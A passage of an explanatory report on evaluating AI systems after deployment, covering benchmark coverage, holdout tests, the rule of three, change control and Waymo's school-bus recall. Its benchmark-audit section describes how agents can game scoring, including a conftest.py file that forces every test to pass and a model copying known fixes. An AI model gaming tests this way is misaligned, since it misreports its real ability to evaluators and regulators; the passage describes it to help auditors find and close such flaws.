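| Critical failures | +4.7 percentage points | +4.0 percentage points |

Reviewers' overall impressions fell after the release and critical failures rose, but an approver who saw only the index would have concluded that the release improved Zara. The release may have fixed some faults and introduced a worse one, or Zara's recording system may have caused the worse results. If an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, the system could start a second recording that overwrote the first. Reviewers would probably have marked such a recording as lost data or mismatched sound and picture, and mismatches made up 73% of all critical failures.

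The company's log mentions the recording defect in an entry of 9 August but does not show when it began. The software for handling reconnections dates from March, so the defect may have existed before the release. In that case, the defect could explain a *rise* in April only if more applicants began to lose their connection, and the release itself could have caused that.

Other changes were missing from the log too. The largest jump in the index, 0.34 SD, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. Possible reasons include an unlogged change to a setting, an unannounced update by the model's supplier, and a different mix of applicants. A stricter reviewer had also joined in May, scoring the same batches 0.79 SD lower than the first reviewer. The raw average stayed almost flat, while the adjusted index rose by 0.53 SD between March and August. A log of changes should therefore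 include changes of reviewer and changes to any AI model that does the scoring.

The placebo date is informative for the index and the overall impression, which hardly changed after 23 April, but not for critical failures, because three of the four batches around each date are the same. Four batches are also too few for a reliable test. The rise in the index after the April release has a p-value of 0.008 if the test treats every recording as independent, but 0.29 if it allows recordings from the same batch to be correlated.

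Difference-in-differences was not a good option either. Zhang and Esposito used it to estimate a gain of 0.10 SD from a release on 16 July, with the company's pre-release test version as the comparison group. But the test version receives changes before the public version does, so the comparison group already had the change.

Complaints from applicants would have been more useful, because people notice when a call fails but not when a file is overwritten afterwards. The company only began counting support tickets by category on 4 May, too late to measure the effect of the April release. From then until September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical problems, which Zara would not be expected to affect. This fits the later improvement in the index, but the comparison is valid only if growth and new types of applicant affected both kinds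 of ticket equally. The estimated fall also ranges from 8% to 18% a month depending on the period.

A two-by-two rollout would have separated the effect of the release from that of the recording defect. It would randomly assign applicants to the old or new release and to the existing or a corrected recording system. The table gives invented critical-failure rates for three possible explanations.

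| Group | The new release really fails more often | The new release causes more reconnections, which damage recordings | The recording defect happened to begin at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release, existing recorder | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| New release, existing recorder | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Old release, corrected recorder | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| New release, corrected recorder | 8% | 3% | 3% |

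An ordinary holdback on the old release would have covered only the first two rows. It could have shown whether the release caused the rise, but the corrected recorder is needed to tell whether the interviews themselves or only the recordings had got worse. If the company did not know about the defect in April, it could not have planned this test then. A second, independent recording of each interview would have served the same purpose without anyone knowing about the defect in advance.

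Detecting a rise from 3% to 8% would take roughly 320 recordings per group, or about 1,300 in all. Zara conducts at least 32,000 interviews a week, so the test would be limited by reviewers' time. Reviewers cost the company an average of about $13 per recording, so the test would cost roughly $17,000.

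## How to test benchmark coverage and when old evidence still counts

An approver who relies on a benchmark score has to find out how closely the benchmark's tasks match the work the AI system receives, because a benchmark, unlike a randomised rollout, does not test the system on that work. The score also applies only to the tested version, and most AI systems change after approval.

### Comparing the test with the real work

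To describe a workload, an organisation can take a random sample of recent jobs and sort them by features that might affect the result. For a coding agent, these could be the programming language and the size of the change, and for a medical model, the patient's age and the type of scanner. The organisation then sorts the benchmark's tasks the same way and compares the share of jobs and tasks in each category.

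In this invented example, an online shop wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails. The agent scored 87% on a benchmark of 1,000 emails.

| Type of email | Share of benchmark | Share of real emails | Correct answers on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 60% | 30% | 95% |
| Refunds | 30% | 35% | 80% |
| Complaints | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Any type, not in English | 0% | 15% | Unknown |

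Weighting each result by its share of the real emails gives:

0.30 × 95% + 0.35 × 80% + 0.20 × 60% = 68.5%

The other 15% of emails could add 0 to 15 points, so the agent would answer between 68.5% and 83.5% of all emails correctly. It can't reach 87% even if it answers every foreign-language email correctly. The agent scores 81% (68.5 / 85) on the types the benchmark covers, but using that figure for all emails assumes it does equally well in other languages. If the shop requires 80% overall, the agent has to answer about 77% of the foreign-language emails correctly, so the shop should test those next.

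Reweighting assumes that the benchmark's emails resemble the real ones within each type. If its complaints are shorter and clearer than real ones, the 60% figure is too high. Dividing the emails into narrower types reduces this problem but leaves fewer test emails in each. Each type's share also depends on what the shop counts, as with the short and long jobs in the first section's invented example. The shares may change once customers know that a machine is answering.

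### When the benchmark measures a different property

Reweighting does not help if the decision depends on something the benchmark never measured. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, report that prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 94.98% of the time for the benchmark but only 10.07% of the time for deployment. They call this percentage "coverage", but it does not measure how much of a real workload the benchmark contained.

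The researchers calibrated their intervals on a quantity that the benchmark measured, and 94.98% of them contained its true value. When they applied the same intervals to a second quantity, which the benchmark had not measured, only 10.07% contained the true value. Calibrating on the second quantity raised the figure to 94.42%. The data were artificial and constructed so that the two quantities could diverge, so 10.07% is not an estimate of how badly real benchmarks fail, but the result shows that a margin of error that is accurate for one outcome can be badly wrong for another.

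Mansouri and Arai also used real data from Tox21, a public collection of laboratory tests on chemicals. They grouped compounds with identical results on seven tests, then compared their results on another test, for a response to cell stress. They report that 97.9% of the groups were mixed, meaning that compounds in the same group had different results on that other test. This figure needs careful reading because a single exception makes a group mixed. Predicting the majority result in each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of compounds.

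Sending the unsettled compounds for the missing test cut the errors to 0.027%, but more than 99% of the compounds were unsettled. By the paper's calculation, this testing is worthwhile only if one test costs less than 1.18% as much as one wrong decision. An approver can use the paper's basic check without the mathematics by asking whether two systems with the same score could call for different decisions.

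### Holding out whole groups

Cases from one hospital share its equipment, codes and habits, and files from one software project share a style and often whole functions. With a random split, a model can score well by learning these peculiarities, as happened with the changed hospital codes. If developers keep a whole hospital, year or project out of training and test only on that, as Nestor and colleagues did with later years, learning these peculiarities no longer helps.

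The group to hold out depends on how the organisation will use the system. A model intended for new hospitals needs a test on hospitals left out of its training data, and a model intended for use next year needs a test on data from later years than its training data. With ten hospitals, developers can train the model ten times, each time leaving out a different hospital and testing on it, and report all ten results. The worst result matters as well as the average, because the next hospital may resemble the one where the model performed worst.

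A small number of groups limits precision even when there are many cases. Suppose a model gets 80% right on 50 cases from each of ten hospitals. Treating all 500 cases as independent gives a margin of error of 3.5 points. If results from the same hospital have a correlation of 0.1, the cases provide only as much information about hospitals in general as 85 independent ones:

500 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1) = 85

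The margin is then about 8.5 points. Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals would reduce it only slightly, while adding hospitals would reduce it much more.

This kind of test can be too hard for some decisions. If a hospital will always retrain the model on its own records, it will not use a model trained without them. Holding out only the most recent months of records would be fairer.

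### Automated audits of benchmarks

Matching tasks don't help if an agent can score without doing them. BenchJack, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a coding agent to look for such faults before anyone relies on the scores. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. It first maps how the benchmark runs and where the scoring software handles anything the agent controls. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw the researchers had identified from past cases. Finally, it writes a working exploit, which must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to an agent during the test.

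Three of the eight flaws give the agent too much access. The agent may share an environment with the scoring software, be able to reach the answers, or have permissions it does not need. The other five are in the scoring. The software may run code the agent supplies, rely on output the agent can alter, pass instructions hidden in an answer to an AI judge, accept answers for matching a few keywords, or check something easier than the task.

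An agent can exploit SWE-bench by adding a nine-line file named `conftest.py` to a project's main folder. The testing tool PyTest loads this file automatically, and the file can change every test result to a pass. SWE-bench restores its own test files before scoring but does not remove new ones.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and report 219 flaws. The exploits scored nearly 100% on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. A coding agent then patched each benchmark, which stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched for new exploits, only four benchmarks had improved by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. In the weakest designs, the agent being tested and the scoring software run together, and a patch does not separate them. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable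 tasks below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them.

These figures show what an agent *could* do, not that published scores are false. But cheating does occur. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose makers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history, and without those answers its score would be about 61%. Finding no exploit is weaker evidence than finding one, since a better attacker might succeed where BenchJack failed.

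Other tools look for faults in the tasks themselves. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which compares a benchmark's instructions, solutions and scoring programs to find cases where it would reject a valid answer. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar tool that records which files support each suspected fault and how the fault would affect the evaluation, so that a person can check it. At prices like BenchGuard's, an organisation can afford to audit a benchmark before using it, but a benchmark with no faults may still include no tasks like the organisation's own work.

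### Stating what the evidence is for

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an *evaluation contract* before they use operating data to compare systems. The contract lists the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. The table shows the five items in the contract, with the email agent as an invented example.

| Item | What the evaluator specifies | For the email agent |
|---|---|---|
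| Construct | The ability in question and an outcome that represents it | Correct answers as judged by staff, not the share of customers who stop writing |
| Exposure | The opportunities over which to count successes or failures | Every email sent to the agent, including those it passes to staff |
| Domain | The conditions to which the claim applies | English emails about deliveries, refunds and complaints |
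| Capture | How people or software record and classify events | Two employees check 200 random emails each week |
| Governance | Who holds the data, who chose the comparison, and who can check it | The shop keeps its own sample, because the supplier built the benchmark |

Lin and colleagues advise starting with the claim and working back to the data it needs, preferably before deployment, because missing exposure data may be impossible to recover later. NHTSA had this problem with Tesla's mileage. The contract is only a proposal and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so two evaluators could fill in all five items honestly and still disagree about whether to approve the agent.

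For an agent that works with people, the claim also has to include how much of its work they check. READY, a method from the AI data company Scale AI, searches for the rule that meets a reliability target with the least human review, then freezes that rule and tests it on new cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to audits of patient records. Without help, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 audits. The method assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases, so the result would not automatically apply at another hospital.

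How strong the evidence must be depends on who is using it. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that developers mainly need to know whether a change is an improvement, while a regulator needs to know whether the system is good enough. A benchmark can show that a system has improved without showing that it is good enough. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old one, but their ranking hardly changed. Rankings are not always so stable, and they can change if some developers train for the test more than others.

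A developer who relies on a misleading score usually loses some time and computing, but if a regulator approves an unsafe system, the harm falls on people who had no part in the evaluation. A company can often run a small pilot before it commits. A regulator has less scope to do this, and it has to deal with companies that optimise for whatever test it sets.

### The rule of three

Regulators often see a record with no failures and have to decide how much it proves. If a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

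(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 50 trials without a failure, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 6%, close to the exact 5.8% that Mansouri and Arai calculate. The limit is higher if there are failures.

| Failures in *n* trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 3,000 |
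| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 6,300 |

The rule assumes that someone would have noticed every failure, the trials resemble future use, and the system stayed the same throughout. An update breaks the last assumption. The old trials are still evidence about faults both versions share, but not about a fault the update introduced.

For example, suppose one update in 20 introduces a fault that makes the system fail in 1% of cases. However many clean trials the old version had, the new one starts with a 5% chance of having the fault. After 300 clean trials of the new version, the chance is:

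0.05 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ÷ (0.05 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.95) = 0.3%

An organisation may therefore not need to repeat all the old trials, but it needs some new ones, and more of them if a new fault would rarely cause a failure. It needs fewer if it can show that the change cannot affect the behaviour in question. That may be possible if the change is a new colour on a screen, but it is very hard for a retrained neural network, because training can change almost every parameter.

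### Two sets of rules for evidence after a change

IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic and programmable control systems, lets an engineer rely on the record of a component that is *proven in use*. The component must have a clearly limited function, and the record must come from a specific configuration used under the same conditions as the new ones, or close enough to them. The records must also be good enough that dangerous failures would appear in them. The old record counts because the component and its use have hardly changed, so if the conditions of use differ, the engineer has to analyse the differences and test their effect.

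Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain their devices, so the US Food and Drug Administration lets them submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. The plan describes each intended change, how the maker will carry it out and test it, the results it must achieve, and its risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the new version passes the tests. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

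| | Proven in use (IEC 61508) | Predetermined change control plan (FDA) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for relying on an earlier judgement | The component and its conditions of use are almost the same | The regulator approved the type of change and its tests in advance |
| Evidence about the new version | Mostly the old operating record | New tests that the plan requires |
| Main weakness | Frequent updates leave little usable record | The planned tests may miss an unexpected side effect |

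The FDA's approach is more practical for software that changes every few weeks, because any one version would rarely have a record long enough for IEC 61508. But the FDA's approach depends on the maker and the agency foreseeing what a change could damage, which is difficult when one part of the software affects many kinds of behaviour.

### Waymo's update for stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi went past such a bus. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA inferred that similar earlier incidents were likely.

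In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The 100 million miles were driven before this release, so they could not have revealed the new fault.

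The August software release may not explain every case. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations by Waymo cars "since May 2025". If the first was in May, it came before that release.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. The fix made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. The same release contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, so we cannot tell which change helped by comparing incident counts from before and after it. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo maintained its updates had "meaningfully improved" performance. Waymo also said it was confident its cars were safer around school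 buses than human drivers, and that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses and reports violations to the police. In a letter of 20 November, it counted five incidents that month after Waymo's updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, since installation took until 17 November. Records of which software version each car was running would show whether it did.

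The counts for later incidents are clearer. When Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it planned a recall, she quoted a total of 19 from the district's letter. By late January the total was 23, according to Blad. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations since the update, which matches the increase.

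The district's 19 incidents in about 13 weeks of school come to 1.5 a week. If about six of the next nine weeks were school weeks, the four later incidents come to 0.7 a week. This is a fall of about 54%, but a rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 85% to a rise of 35%, and the number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed. The counts are compatible with the improvement Waymo claimed, but its cars were still passing stopped buses.

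One of these later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation board, says the assistant answered "No" and the car then passed the bus, as did five other vehicles. The November fix concerned how the software weighed stopping against blocking traffic, so testing that decision alone would not have covered a wrong answer from a person. The board has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

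On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

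That reply is stronger evidence than Waymo's earlier statements. Waymo had linked 12 citations to the original fault over seven weeks in the autumn of 2025, or 1.7 a week. With no citations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 a week, which is more than 90% lower. The comparison holds only if cameras and police caught violations as often as before. Citations also miss some events, including the first one that Waymo traced to the fault. And an improvement from March onwards may have come from later updates, so it would not show that the November fix was adequate.

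Waymo could provide better evidence from its own records, since it says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, ten weeks without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, provided that Waymo detected every failure and did not change the relevant software. The investigation was still open on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished installing another update on 6 November, which changed how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic.
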